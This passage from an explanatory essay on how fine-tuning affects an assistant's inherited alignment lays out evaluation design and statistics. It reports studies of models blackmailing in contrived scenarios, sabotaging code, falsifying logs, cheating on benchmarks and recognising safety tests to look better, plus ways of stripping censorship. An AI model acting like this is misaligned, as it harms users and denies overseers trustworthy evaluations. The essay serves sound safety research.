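Censorship is unusually narrow. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's answers differed significantly from those of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, but not on 100 about sensitive American ones. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't differ significantly even on the Chinese topics, so the result can depend on who runs the model. A fine-tuned model could lose this censorship completely with little effect on the rest of its behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026)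 cites work in which researchers reduced R1's political refusals, by fine-tuning or by editing weights, while largely preserving its other abilities.

Censorship also conflicts with what the model has learned elsewhere. The Qwen models have learned many of the facts they deny, so fine-tuning that makes them more honest in general works against the censorship. Honesty with customers doesn't conflict with the model's knowledge in this way, so it might last longer. But honesty affects far more answers, so slanted fine-tuning data can damage it in more ways.

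Whether a model has kept its alignment also depends on whose intentions count. Casademunt and colleagues' honesty training weakened Qwen's censorship, which made the model less aligned with its developer's rules but more truthful to its users. Anyone using a single score for "alignment kept" would have to count that change as either a loss or a gain.

Albergotti argues that if censorship is easy to remove, other guardrails must be too. That may be true of refusals, which harmless fine-tuning often weakens, but CTGT's experiment isn't evidence for it, because the experiment removed no censorship and didn't test general safety. If the broadband company built its bot on Qwen and the bot still avoided questions about Tiananmen, the company would know that one of Qwen's tendencies had survived fine-tuning on the support chats. It would have to test separately whether the bot would advise someone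 to lie to an elderly father about his car.

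## How should a test be designed?

Better planning would have prevented problems in several of the studies described so far. Ito and Takaguchi couldn't match the Japanese models to their starting models. Fraser and colleagues may have begun with models that had no assistant training, and CTGT's American starting model never had the censorship that CTGT was testing for.

Suppose the broadband company has 5,000 support chats to fine-tune on and wants to know whether the bot's answers about elderly parents will still reflect the assistant it started from.

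### Fix the starting model and the settings

The company should first record the exact checkpoint it will fine-tune and whether that checkpoint has already had assistant training. It should also use the same system prompt, chat format, numerical precision and sampling temperature (which controls how random the word choice is) in every test. If it tested the assistant with one system prompt and the finished bot with another, any change in the answers might come from the prompt.

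A test should use the same temperature that customers will get. Testers sometimes lower it to make the scores steadier, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it also changes how the model behaves. For example, suppose that at a normal temperature a model answers a question with one misaligned word 40% of the time and one aligned word the other 60%. At temperature zero, it will never give the misaligned answer, because it always picks the most likely word.

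### Audit the fine-tuning data

If the chats discuss elderly parents, the bot may have learned its answers from those chats, and the company could mistake this for inheritance or spillover.

A keyword search of the fine-tuning data for "father", "elderly" and "driving" finds the obvious overlaps in minutes. It would miss a chat in which a customer asks how to cut off their mother's internet without telling her, even though that is nearly the same problem as the one about the father's car.

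An embedding search would probably find that chat. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test question, the company can read the 20 most similar chats. If it has the assistant's weights, it can also rank the chats by the assistant's own activations, which helped Li, Dai and colleagues predict which questions would get malicious answers.

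Someone also has to read a sample of the chats, because neither search is good at detecting attitude. Graham and colleagues ran a keyword filter and read every training answer, but their datasets had no more than 200 examples each. The company might read 300 chats at random. If none of them touches on family matters, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the chats do. Random reading can't replace the searches, though, because there could still be almost 50 such chats, and 50 examples were enough to repair the privacy answers in Bakman and colleagues' experiment.

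### Write questions at graded distances

A single set of "unrelated" questions can't show how far a change extends. The company needs several sets, at different distances from the chats.

| Distance from the chats | Example | What the answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained topic, new wording | "How soon can you end my contract?" | Whether the bot learned the chats at all |
| Close in subject | "My gym won't let me cancel. What can I do?" | Whether the lesson extends to other contracts |
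| Close in attitude | "Should I tell my boss the mistake was mine?" | Whether evasiveness has spread |
| Target topic | "How can I stop my father driving without him noticing?" | Whether answers about elderly parents have changed |
| Control | "How long should I roast a chicken?" | Whether style or ability has changed |

The questions on the trained topic are easy to forget, but a test needs them to check that the bot learned to invent delays. If it didn't, its unchanged answers about the father's car don't show whether alignment survives such training. The control questions help avoid mistaking a general change of style for a change in alignment.

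The company should write all the questions before it sees any results, so that nobody can pick the ones with the most interesting answers. Someone who hasn't read the chats should write some of them. Graham and colleagues, who also chose their test categories by hand, acknowledge that their method can't detect kinds of shift they didn't anticipate.

### Measure the starting model in the same format

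The next step is to ask the starting model every question in the same format the company will use after fine-tuning. Without these results, the company could blame the chats for a fault the model already had.

This is harder with a pretrained-only model, because it may ramble instead of answering, and a judge may mark the rambling as harmless.

Two-option questions get round this, because the model doesn't have to write a reply. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Miller recommends this for multiple-choice tests in general, since it removes the chance involved in sampling an answer. If B is the misaligned option,

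misaligned rate = P(B) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose P(A) is 6% and P(B) is 2%. The rate of B is 2/(6 + 2), or 25%, but the model gave 92% of its probability to tokens that weren't answers, so the prompt has failed and the tester should try another. Asking each question with the options in both orders keeps a general preference for the letter A from affecting the result.

Itzhak and colleagues used bias scores with a different built-in safeguard. Each score is the difference between a model's answers to two nearly identical prompts, so tendencies that affect both answers equally cancel out.

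For free-form answers, the tester can put a few sample exchanges before the question to show the model that it should reply. The samples should be about a topic such as spelling, so that they don't demonstrate good or bad conduct. Every model should get the same samples. Judges need a separate label for replies that still don't answer the question.

### Cross-tune at least two starting models

A test should compare at least two base models that differ on the target topic, because almost any assistant might give the same good advice. Both should be fine-tuned on the same chats with the same settings. If their answers on the topic still differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the base models.

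Cross-tuning trains every starting model on each of at least two datasets, so two models and two datasets give four combinations. Itzhak and colleagues, who introduced the term, stated in advance what results to expect under each explanation. For example, a mixed result would mean that the starting model and the data both contribute, or that the effects are too small to detect.

The starting models must differ by more than the random variation between training runs, or the experiment can't show whether their difference survives fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 partly because the finished versions had significant biases in opposite directions. But existing models like these usually also differ in size, architecture and much else, so the experiment can't identify which difference caused the result. Tice and colleagues could identify the cause because they trained their own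 models and varied only the text about AI.

Both models also have to learn the chats about equally well, because a model that hardly learned them would keep its old answers everywhere and its alignment would look robust. The questions on the trained topic can be used to check this. Before their main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues similarly required their LoRA training to improve scores on a general knowledge test by at least 85% as much as the original developers' fine-tuning had.

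### Add a neutral dataset

The second dataset should be neutral. Training on 5,000 short, polite replies about any topic might erode an assistant's caution or change its style. If the neutral dataset has the same effect as the support chats, the way the chats handle cancellations isn't the cause.

When a test compares models fine-tuned on different datasets, length, tone, amount of training and everything else except the content of interest should be the same. Fraser and colleagues point out that if two datasets differ in size, training for the same number of passes gives the model with the larger dataset more training steps. Matching the number of examples isn't always enough. Their two datasets each had 14,624 examples, but fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service cost $37.95 with one and $17.42 with the other, because the examples in the first were longer.

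Graham and colleagues matched their datasets closely by having Claude write every version of an answer in one go, with instructions to vary only the viewpoint. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the answers. Using models from different families makes it less likely that the model generating the data will pass on its traits through data that look harmless, as happened in the experiment with number sequences.

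Chats about changing an address would make a more nearly neutral dataset, because the agents have nothing to hide. If the company instead rewrites the cancellation chats so that the agents are honest, the dataset will have the opposite slant, and the comparison will show the difference between honest and dishonest training. The company should still compare the results with the starting model, because even fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

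If the models are only pretrained, training on the neutral dataset also teaches them to answer questions, so the gap between them after neutral training may be a better baseline than the gap between their raw continuations.

### Repeat the training and score blind

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because a random seed determines things like the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in the seed. Their average scores were spread over 7.7 points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method in the study. So if the company trains each combination only once, it may mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of the chats.

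The company needs several runs of each combination, because asking more questions only gives a more precise score for a model that did well by chance. Its error estimates should reflect the number of runs as well as the number of questions. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a method for this, the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new random samples from both the runs and the questions and records how much the result varies.

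The judges shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, or they may find the misalignment they expect. The company can shuffle the answers from all versions together and remove the labels. A judge may still guess that a reply beginning "Thank you for getting in touch" comes from a model trained on support chats.

Using a second judge from another model family makes it less likely that the result reflects one judge's preferences. People should also label a sample of the answers, because two automated judges can make the same mistake. In its developers' tests, the automated judge that Fraser and colleagues used had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human labels (kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance).

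The company should also fix its scoring rules in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same output from one model on a school mathematics test using two rules for finding the final answer in the text. Accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other.

### A worked example

Suppose the company cross-tunes two assistants, A and B, on its support chats and on neutral chats about changes of address. The invented figures below are the rates of misaligned answers to questions about elderly parents, averaged over several runs.

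| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| After the support chats | 12% | 34% | 22 points |
| After the neutral chats | 6% | 29% | 23 points |

The persistence ratio is the share of the original gap that remains after identical fine-tuning:

persistence ratio = gap after ÷ gap before = 22 ÷ 25 = 0.88

A ratio of 1 means the gap is as large as before, and 0 means the two models now have the same rate. A negative ratio means the model that had the higher rate now has the lower one.

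To find the effect of the chats' content, the company compares the rates after the support chats with those after the neutral chats. The difference is 12 − 6 = 6 points for A and 34 − 29 = 5 points for B, an average of 5.5. Comparing A with its rate before fine-tuning would have given 7 points, but one of those points also appeared after the neutral chats.

In this case, the choice of starting assistant changed the finished bot's rate by 22 points, and the content of the chats made both bots somewhat worse. The ratio alone would not have shown the effect of the chats. If the support chats had raised both rates by 40 points, to 45% and 70%, the ratio would have been 1.

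Suppose instead that the rates after the support chats had been 20% and 22.5%. The gap would be 2.5 points and the ratio 0.1, so knowing which assistant the company started from would tell us very little about the bot. Compared with the neutral chats, the support chats would have made A worse by 14 points and B better by 6.5. Because these shifts partly cancel, their average is only 3.75 points, less than in the first case, even though the data had much more influence. The company should therefore report the shift for each model as well as the average.

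### Rates near 0% or 100%

The persistence ratio can mislead when the rates are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the support chats had made both models more careful, with misaligned rates of 0.5% for A and 3% for B. The gap is again 2.5 points and the ratio is 0.1. But B is still six times as likely as A to give a misaligned answer, as it was before fine-tuning. The gap shrank mainly because both rates are now close to zero.

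Working in log-odds helps to tell the two cases apart.

| Rates after fine-tuning | Ratio in percentage points | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 34% | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 20% and 22.5% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.5% and 3% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Neither scale is the correct one. Percentage points are closer to what matters to customers, since they show how many more bad answers one bot gives than the other. Log-odds are often better for comparing how far training has moved two models, but they become very unstable near 0% and 100% and are undefined at exactly 0%. The company should publish the rates along with either ratio. If a model gives no misaligned answers, the company should add harder questions, because a score of zero can't show whether fine-tuning has made the model slightly safer or brought it close to giving misaligned answers.

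The ratio is also unreliable when the gap before fine-tuning is small, because the ratio divides by that gap. Even with the large starting gap in the first example, testing each model on 353 separate questions would give a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.2, before allowing for differences between runs. With a starting gap of 3 points, the ratio would have been almost meaningless.

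### How many questions?

The company wants to be able to tell A's 12% after the support chats from its 6% after the neutral ones. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 6% and 12%, the term in square brackets is 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162, and the squared difference is 0.0036. So

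n ≈ 7.85 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 353

Each version of the model must answer about 353 independent questions. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 356. The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks, and telling 6% from 9% would take more than 1,200 questions.

The questions have to be independent, so 36 questions with ten rewordings each don't count as 360. Miller gives the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average. To make up for that, a tester would need about nine times as many questions.

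Sampling several answers to each question makes a test more sensitive, but only up to a limit. In another of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one sample per question to 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, more samples could not reduce it below about 6.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

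Giving both versions the same questions and comparing them one question at a time usually reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose A gives misaligned answers to 8% of the questions only after the support chats and to 2% only after the neutral chats. The difference is still 6 points, but about 210 questions are enough, because questions on which both versions get the same verdict no longer add noise.

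*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for such paired comparisons. The software also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters if the company tests many topics. With 20 topics and a 5% significance level, one topic on average will look changed by chance even if fine-tuning did nothing. When more than two versions answer the same questions, as in cross-tuning, the company can analyse them together with the methods in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

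None of these figures allows for variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates a standard deviation between runs of about 4.4 points. If the company's runs varied as much, it would need at least 20 runs, five for each of the four combinations, to reliably detect an average content effect of 5.5 points. The variation could well be smaller for a model that rarely misbehaves, so a few pilot runs would be sensible first.

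### Claiming that nothing changed

A went from 5% to 6% after the neutral chats. This difference is not significant, but the company can't conclude from that that nothing changed. Gan explains that either there is no real effect or the study was too small to find it, and the test doesn't show which. With only ten questions before and ten after, for example, the company would probably miss even a rise from 5% to 30%.

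The company needs an equivalence test to support a claim of no change. It first chooses a margin, the largest change it would consider unimportant, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger change in either direction. This procedure, called two one-sided tests, supports the claim at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

Suppose the company sets a margin of 3 points and asks 353 questions before and after the neutral training. The verdict changes on 6% of the questions. The 90% interval around the 1-point rise runs from −1.1 to 3.1 points. The rise isn't statistically significant, but the equivalence test also fails because the interval extends past 3 points. The company therefore doesn't yet know whether the change is within its margin.

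Singh gives a formula for planning such a test, where d is the share of questions whose verdict changes and m is the margin:

n = (1.645 + z)² × d ÷ m²

Singh sets z to 0.84 for 80% power, assuming that the true change is zero. However, both one-sided tests have to succeed, and with that value that happens only about 60% of the time. Power of 80% requires a z of 1.28, which gives about 570 questions in this example. If the true change is 1 point, the company would need about 930 questions, because the true change is closer to the margin.

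The margin should depend on the consequences of an error. If customers ask the bot 10,000 questions a month about family matters, a margin of 3 points means accepting up to 300 extra misaligned answers a month, which the company may decide is too many.

Researchers also have to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick one wide enough for the test to succeed. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' activations, labels one analysis exploratory because a reviewer suggested its 7-point margin after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within that margin. Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the neutral chats, that would be 3.1 points, and readers could decide whether it is small enough.

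Few researchers do any of this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the average. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A bot could likewise become more honest about money and less honest about health, with no change in its overall score. The company should therefore read the answers whose verdicts changed and report how many changed in each direction.

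### With one starting model, or only an API

Many companies can't afford to cross-tune. With only model A, the broadband company could still compare tuning on the support chats with tuning on the neutral ones, and find the 6-point effect of the support chats' content. It could also add a dataset with the opposite slant to separate spillover from erosion. But it couldn't calculate a persistence ratio, and if an answer stayed the same, it couldn't tell whether the cause was particular to A.

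To avoid this problem, the company could train a copy of A to be less honest about family matters, then fine-tune both the original and the copy on the support chats and measure how much of the difference remains. The two models would have the same size and architecture and nearly all the same training, so fewer other differences could affect the result than in a comparison of A and B. However, fine-tuning may remove a tendency added in a short training run more easily than one that A acquired over months, so a high ratio would be more informative than a low one.

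A company that can reach a model only through its developer's API (a service for sending the model requests over the internet) can still run most of the procedure if the API offers fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues did their main experiments with GPT-4.1 this way. Two models from the same provider can serve as the two starting models. However, the company loses access to the activations and control over the training.

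Fine-tuning through a company's service gives the tester less control, which can change the result. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it became less harmful, while the open models they fine-tuned on the same datasets became more harmful. The researchers think OpenAI had added safety measures to the fine-tuning process or to the finished model. If so, the test measured the effect of the whole service and can't show what the data alone would have done. That may be enough for a customer who will use the same service, but it isn't good evidence about fine-tuning in general.

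Providers can also interrupt a test. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because their safety benchmark includes requests to promote political beliefs, and the researchers had to drop ten questions. Providers also retire old models, so the company should save every answer from the starting model while it is still available.

If the service doesn't allow fine-tuning, the company can put a few of the chats into the prompt and see which answers change. Graham and colleagues' few-shot comparison suggests that this gives some idea of the direction of spillover but can miss large effects. Prompting can't test whether the starting model's alignment would survive fine-tuning, because the weights never change.

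## How should the results be read?

The broadband company has now fine-tuned assistants A and B on its support chats, and separately on neutral chats about changes of address. Before fine-tuning, A gave misaligned answers to 5% of the questions about elderly parents, and B to 30%. The table shows four patterns the company might find. The figures are invented, with A's listed before B's.

| Pattern | After support chats | After neutral chats | Supports | Doesn't support |
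|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays | 12%, 34% | 6%, 29% | The choice of starting assistant still affects the answers | Fine-tuning left the answers alone |
| The gap closes towards the chats' attitude | 44%, 46% | 6%, 29% | Spillover of the agents' dishonesty | The starting assistant makes no difference on any topic |
| The gap closes through a general decline | 44%, 46% | 43%, 45% | Erosion of earlier alignment training | The agents' dishonesty has spread |
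| The models move in different directions | 1%, 34% | 6%, 29% | A joint effect, in which the starting assistant affects what the chats teach | The chats had no effect, since the average shift is zero |

The second and third patterns look the same after the support chats, and only the neutral chats distinguish them. The wording of the answers also helps. A bot that suggests a story about the garage has probably picked up the agents' habits, while one that explains how to disconnect the battery has more likely lost some of its caution.

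Models moving in different directions is good evidence of a joint effect only if they end up further apart, as they do in the table. If A had risen to 20% and B had fallen to 20%, the chats might have taught both assistants the same mixture of candid and evasive advice.

### Why an unchanged answer isn't proof of inheritance

The company can't tell from A's rate alone whether A's honesty survived the support chats. Suppose A's rate is 5% both before and after the chats, but the same chats cut B's rate from 30% to 6%. The chats then evidently teach the good answer themselves, perhaps because the agents often tell customers to speak to the account holder before changing anything, which is also sensible advice about a father's car. In that case, A would have ended up near 5% wherever it had started.

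Both assistants may also have given misaligned answers so rarely that the test couldn't detect a change. An assistant that gives a misaligned answer to one in 1,000 questions on average has a 70% chance of giving none in a test of 353 questions.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, looks for such rare changes by exaggerating the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a misaligned opening from −9 to −7, or from about 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 1,100. Adding that difference of 2 three more times gives log-odds of −1, and the opening then appears 27% of the time. This would show that fine-tuning had moved an answer that looked unchanged, and in which direction, but the 27% isn't an estimate of what customers would see. Goodfire tried the method on fine-tuning data with only a small share of bad examples, where the resulting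 misalignment was otherwise very hard to observe.

### Traits from the model that wrote the data

A fine-tuned model can resemble its base model because a closely related model generated the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind reported a case of this in June 2026, in a study of why deleting bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove a behaviour. The study covered three Gemini behaviours: sometimes doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a highly contrived test, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

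The researchers fine-tuned copies of the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, but with answers from different teachers. One copy got Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others got answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the copy trained on Gemini's answers but not in the one trained on Olmo's. The copies trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers also scored broadly like their teachers. The starting model and the prompts were the same every time, so the differences must have come from the teachers' answers. Someone who had seen only the copy trained on Gemini's answers could easily have blamed these behaviors on Gemini's pretraining.

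The researchers then tried to find the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does date confusion appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind doesn't know whether the remaining answers showed milder signs of the confusion or suggested a character who would have it. Either way, only the replacement gave the model examples of handling dates normally.

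Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led either model to role-play. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a scenario, so a model that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail. This result is less clear-cut than the one for dates because almost every subset they tried affected blackmail, including 89 prompts from a safety dataset that Gemini or Olmo had refused, which made up less than 1% of the data. The finished Olmo model, which they used for comparison, rarely identified the opportunity for blackmail.

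The results for distress were different: changing the prompts reduced it, but changing the teacher made little difference. Gemini still showed significantly more distress than Olmo when both had learned from Olmo's data. This suggests that the gap comes from the pretrained-only model, although Google DeepMind suspects that Olmo's prompts may not specify how a model should react to repeated criticism.

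The broadband company's chats come from human agents, but many companies use a language model to tidy up or expand such data. If this one did, it should have a model from another family do the same to a second copy of the original chats, then fine-tune on each version separately. Deleting suspicious chats and retraining would be a weaker check, because the remaining chats could teach the same thing.

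A teacher can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, which is called **subliminal learning**. The number sequences that spread misalignment, described in an earlier section, are one example. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen2.5 7B assistant that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted replies that contained anything else and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the assistant on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 9% to as much as 50% on questions such as what the copy's favourite animal was.

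The effect was fragile. It reached 50% with a LoRA of rank 32, fell to 10% at rank 512, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt being the same in training and testing. When they removed Qwen's usual system prompt from the test, the rate fell from 50% to 13%. Changing the system prompt for a test could therefore hide the trait completely, while keeping it could lead a tester to overestimate how often the trait would appear in other uses.

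Nief and colleagues' claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA may be too strong. Earlier researchers found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models.

Subliminal learning normally requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, because the link between certain numbers and wolves is a quirk of one network. Google DeepMind therefore doubts that it explains the date confusion, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro began pretraining from different random weights. Subliminal learning is a more plausible explanation when a company fine-tunes an assistant on examples that the assistant itself wrote. Again, using a teacher from another model family would rule it out.

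### Behaviour that depends on the setting

A tendency that fine-tuning appears to have removed can also still show up in a different setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) started with versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, then trained them further on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After 10,000 of these examples, the GPT-4.1 model gave no misaligned answers on the standard questions, but it still gave a substantial number when it had a system prompt about coding. Several other coding-related openings had a similar effect.

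If the company ran only the standard questions, it would conclude that the gap had closed. The result resembles the refusals that returned when Perplexity compressed its retrained version of R1, except that here changing the prompt was enough, without any change to the weights.

Long tasks can also bring out behaviour that short questions miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it gave some staff access to a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when they acted as autonomous agents. Neither report compares a starting model with a fine-tuned one, so they can't show where the failures came from,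 but they do show that a good score in chat is poor evidence of how the same model behaves on long tasks.

The company should therefore ask its bot the question about the father's car in several settings. One should match the support chats as closely as possible, with the same system prompt and a customer's account number at the top. If the bot can send messages or change accounts, another should give it a task where deceiving a relative would be the quickest way to finish. The company must also test the starting assistant in the same settings.

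### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that a model answers testers the same way it answers customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), one limit of fixed tests is that OpenAI's newer models can often detect them and may give the answers that evaluators expect. Inconsistencies in a simulated tool or its data can be enough to reveal the test.

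OpenAI reports in a March 2026 post that its o3 model increasingly wrote that it was in an alignment test as it went through reinforcement learning on ordinary skills. The share of alignment tests in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model now has to allow for test awareness as well.

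Models often look better when they recognize that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. Bharadwaj describes work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models stated more often that they were being tested, which inflated their safety scores. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that adding one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the conclusions very tentative.

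But recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. The models had to respond to events such as warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results a lot, in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false.

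*The Evaluative Other*, by Gravity7, quotes a similar conclusion from Google DeepMind about Gemini. When Gemini took an artificial scenario for a puzzle, it behaved less ethically, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution. A model's behavior therefore seems to depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognizes the test. An honesty test that looks like a puzzle could make an honest model seem dishonest.

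This is a particular problem for comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning might change how often a model recognises tests. If the only effect of training on short support chats were to stop a model like Fable 5.2 from recognising the benchmark as a test, its measured cheating could rise from 7% to 34%. To the company, this would look like severe erosion of the model's alignment, although its behaviour with customers hadn't changed.

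One way to check whether the models' recognizing the test affects their scores is to run it with and without a line stating its purpose, on both the starting assistant and the bot. If the line affects the two models differently, part of the change in scores from the assistant to the bot probably comes from recognition. If it affects neither, the company still can't rule recognition out, because both models may have recognized the test without the line.

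Audits also need to measure how noticing a test changes a model's behavior, not only how often the model notices. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts contained internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

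Real conversations are harder to mistake for a test. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, removed the last reply from each, had five of its recent models write new ones, and graded these for 19 kinds of misaligned or unsafe behaviour. Because WildChat is public, the broadband company could pick out conversations about relatives and have its starting assistant and its bot each write the final reply. OpenAI warns that the conversations may leave out sensitive subjects because people volunteered them, and that people now use AI differently from when WildChat was collected.

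### Do default responses show a model's values?

A default response is weak evidence of values, because models with very different values can give the same one. Suppose the company wants to know whether its bot is honest in general or only when someone seems likely to check. In an ordinary chat, a generally honest bot might answer a question about the father's car honestly 98% of the time, and a bot that is honest only when it expects a check might do so 97% of the time. By the odds formula from the section on starting models, one honest answer multiplies the odds that the bot is honest in general by 98 ÷ 97, or about 1.01, which barely changes them.

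Suppose the bot is working through a backlog of emails overnight, with no sign that anyone will read its replies. If it would answer honestly 95% of the time with an aligned base model and 40% of the time with a misaligned one, an honest answer multiplies the odds that the base model is aligned by about 2.4. The company learns more from a few questions like this than from hundreds in the ordinary chat window.

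Bad answers can mislead too. If Gemini blackmails mainly because it tends to play along with a story, its score on the blackmail test reflects role-play more than any intent to hurt people. Baines and colleagues' clerk showed the opposite mismatch. It still endorsed its charter in conversation after it had stopped following it at work.

One response is that alignment is just behaviour across situations, a form of what philosophers call dispositionalism. On this view, an honest bot is one that tells the truth in a wide enough range of situations, including when nobody is watching. The best argument for this view is that only the bot's behaviour can harm customers. If the bot told the truth in every situation it could meet, a hidden dishonest value would have no effect.

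Its defenders can also point out that internal measurements get their meaning from behaviour. Researchers label a feature "deception" because it tends to be active when a model deceives someone. If the feature were active during thousands of honest answers, it would be sensible to conclude that the label was wrong.

The argument for looking at internal causes is that nobody can test every situation. Testers have to predict how a model will behave in untested ones, and that prediction depends on why it behaved well in the tests. One test in OpenAI's March post gives a model an incentive to falsify a log. Late in o3's reinforcement learning, the model falsified the log in 95.2% of cases, and in 54.9% it reasoned about how something outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. By release, after further training, these rates had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%.

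OpenAI doesn't know whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded, because the test results fit both explanations. But a model that behaves well because it expects monitoring may behave badly when it believes it isn't being monitored, for instance with a customer whose data the company has promised not to keep.

The two positions are closer than they look. Someone who cares only about behaviour has a good reason to read a model's activations if they help predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. Someone who cares about causes needs to look at behaviour to check that they have found the right one. Behaviour is the right standard for the broadband company's decision about whether to release its bot, but once the bot can recognise tests, its behaviour in them alone can't establish that it meets that standard.

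They disagree more about what would count as a deep change. Someone who defines alignment by behaviour would want the bot to stay honest in chat and in long tasks, with and without signs of monitoring, under pressure from the user, and after some further training. Those who look for causes would want evidence that the process behind the answers had changed. For example, researchers might find that strengthening a feature that used to cause evasive replies no longer causes them, or that the bot answers honestly without any internal sign that it expects to be checked.

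Perplexity's R1 1776, whose refusals came back after compression, is a useful test of the two definitions. Someone who uses the definition based on internal causes would say the retraining had been shallow all along, while a defender of the behavioural definition could reply that the change in the original model was real and that compression made a different model. That reply is consistent, but it isn't much use to a company that compresses every model before serving it. Such a company would do better to treat compression as one more situation in which the behaviour has to hold.

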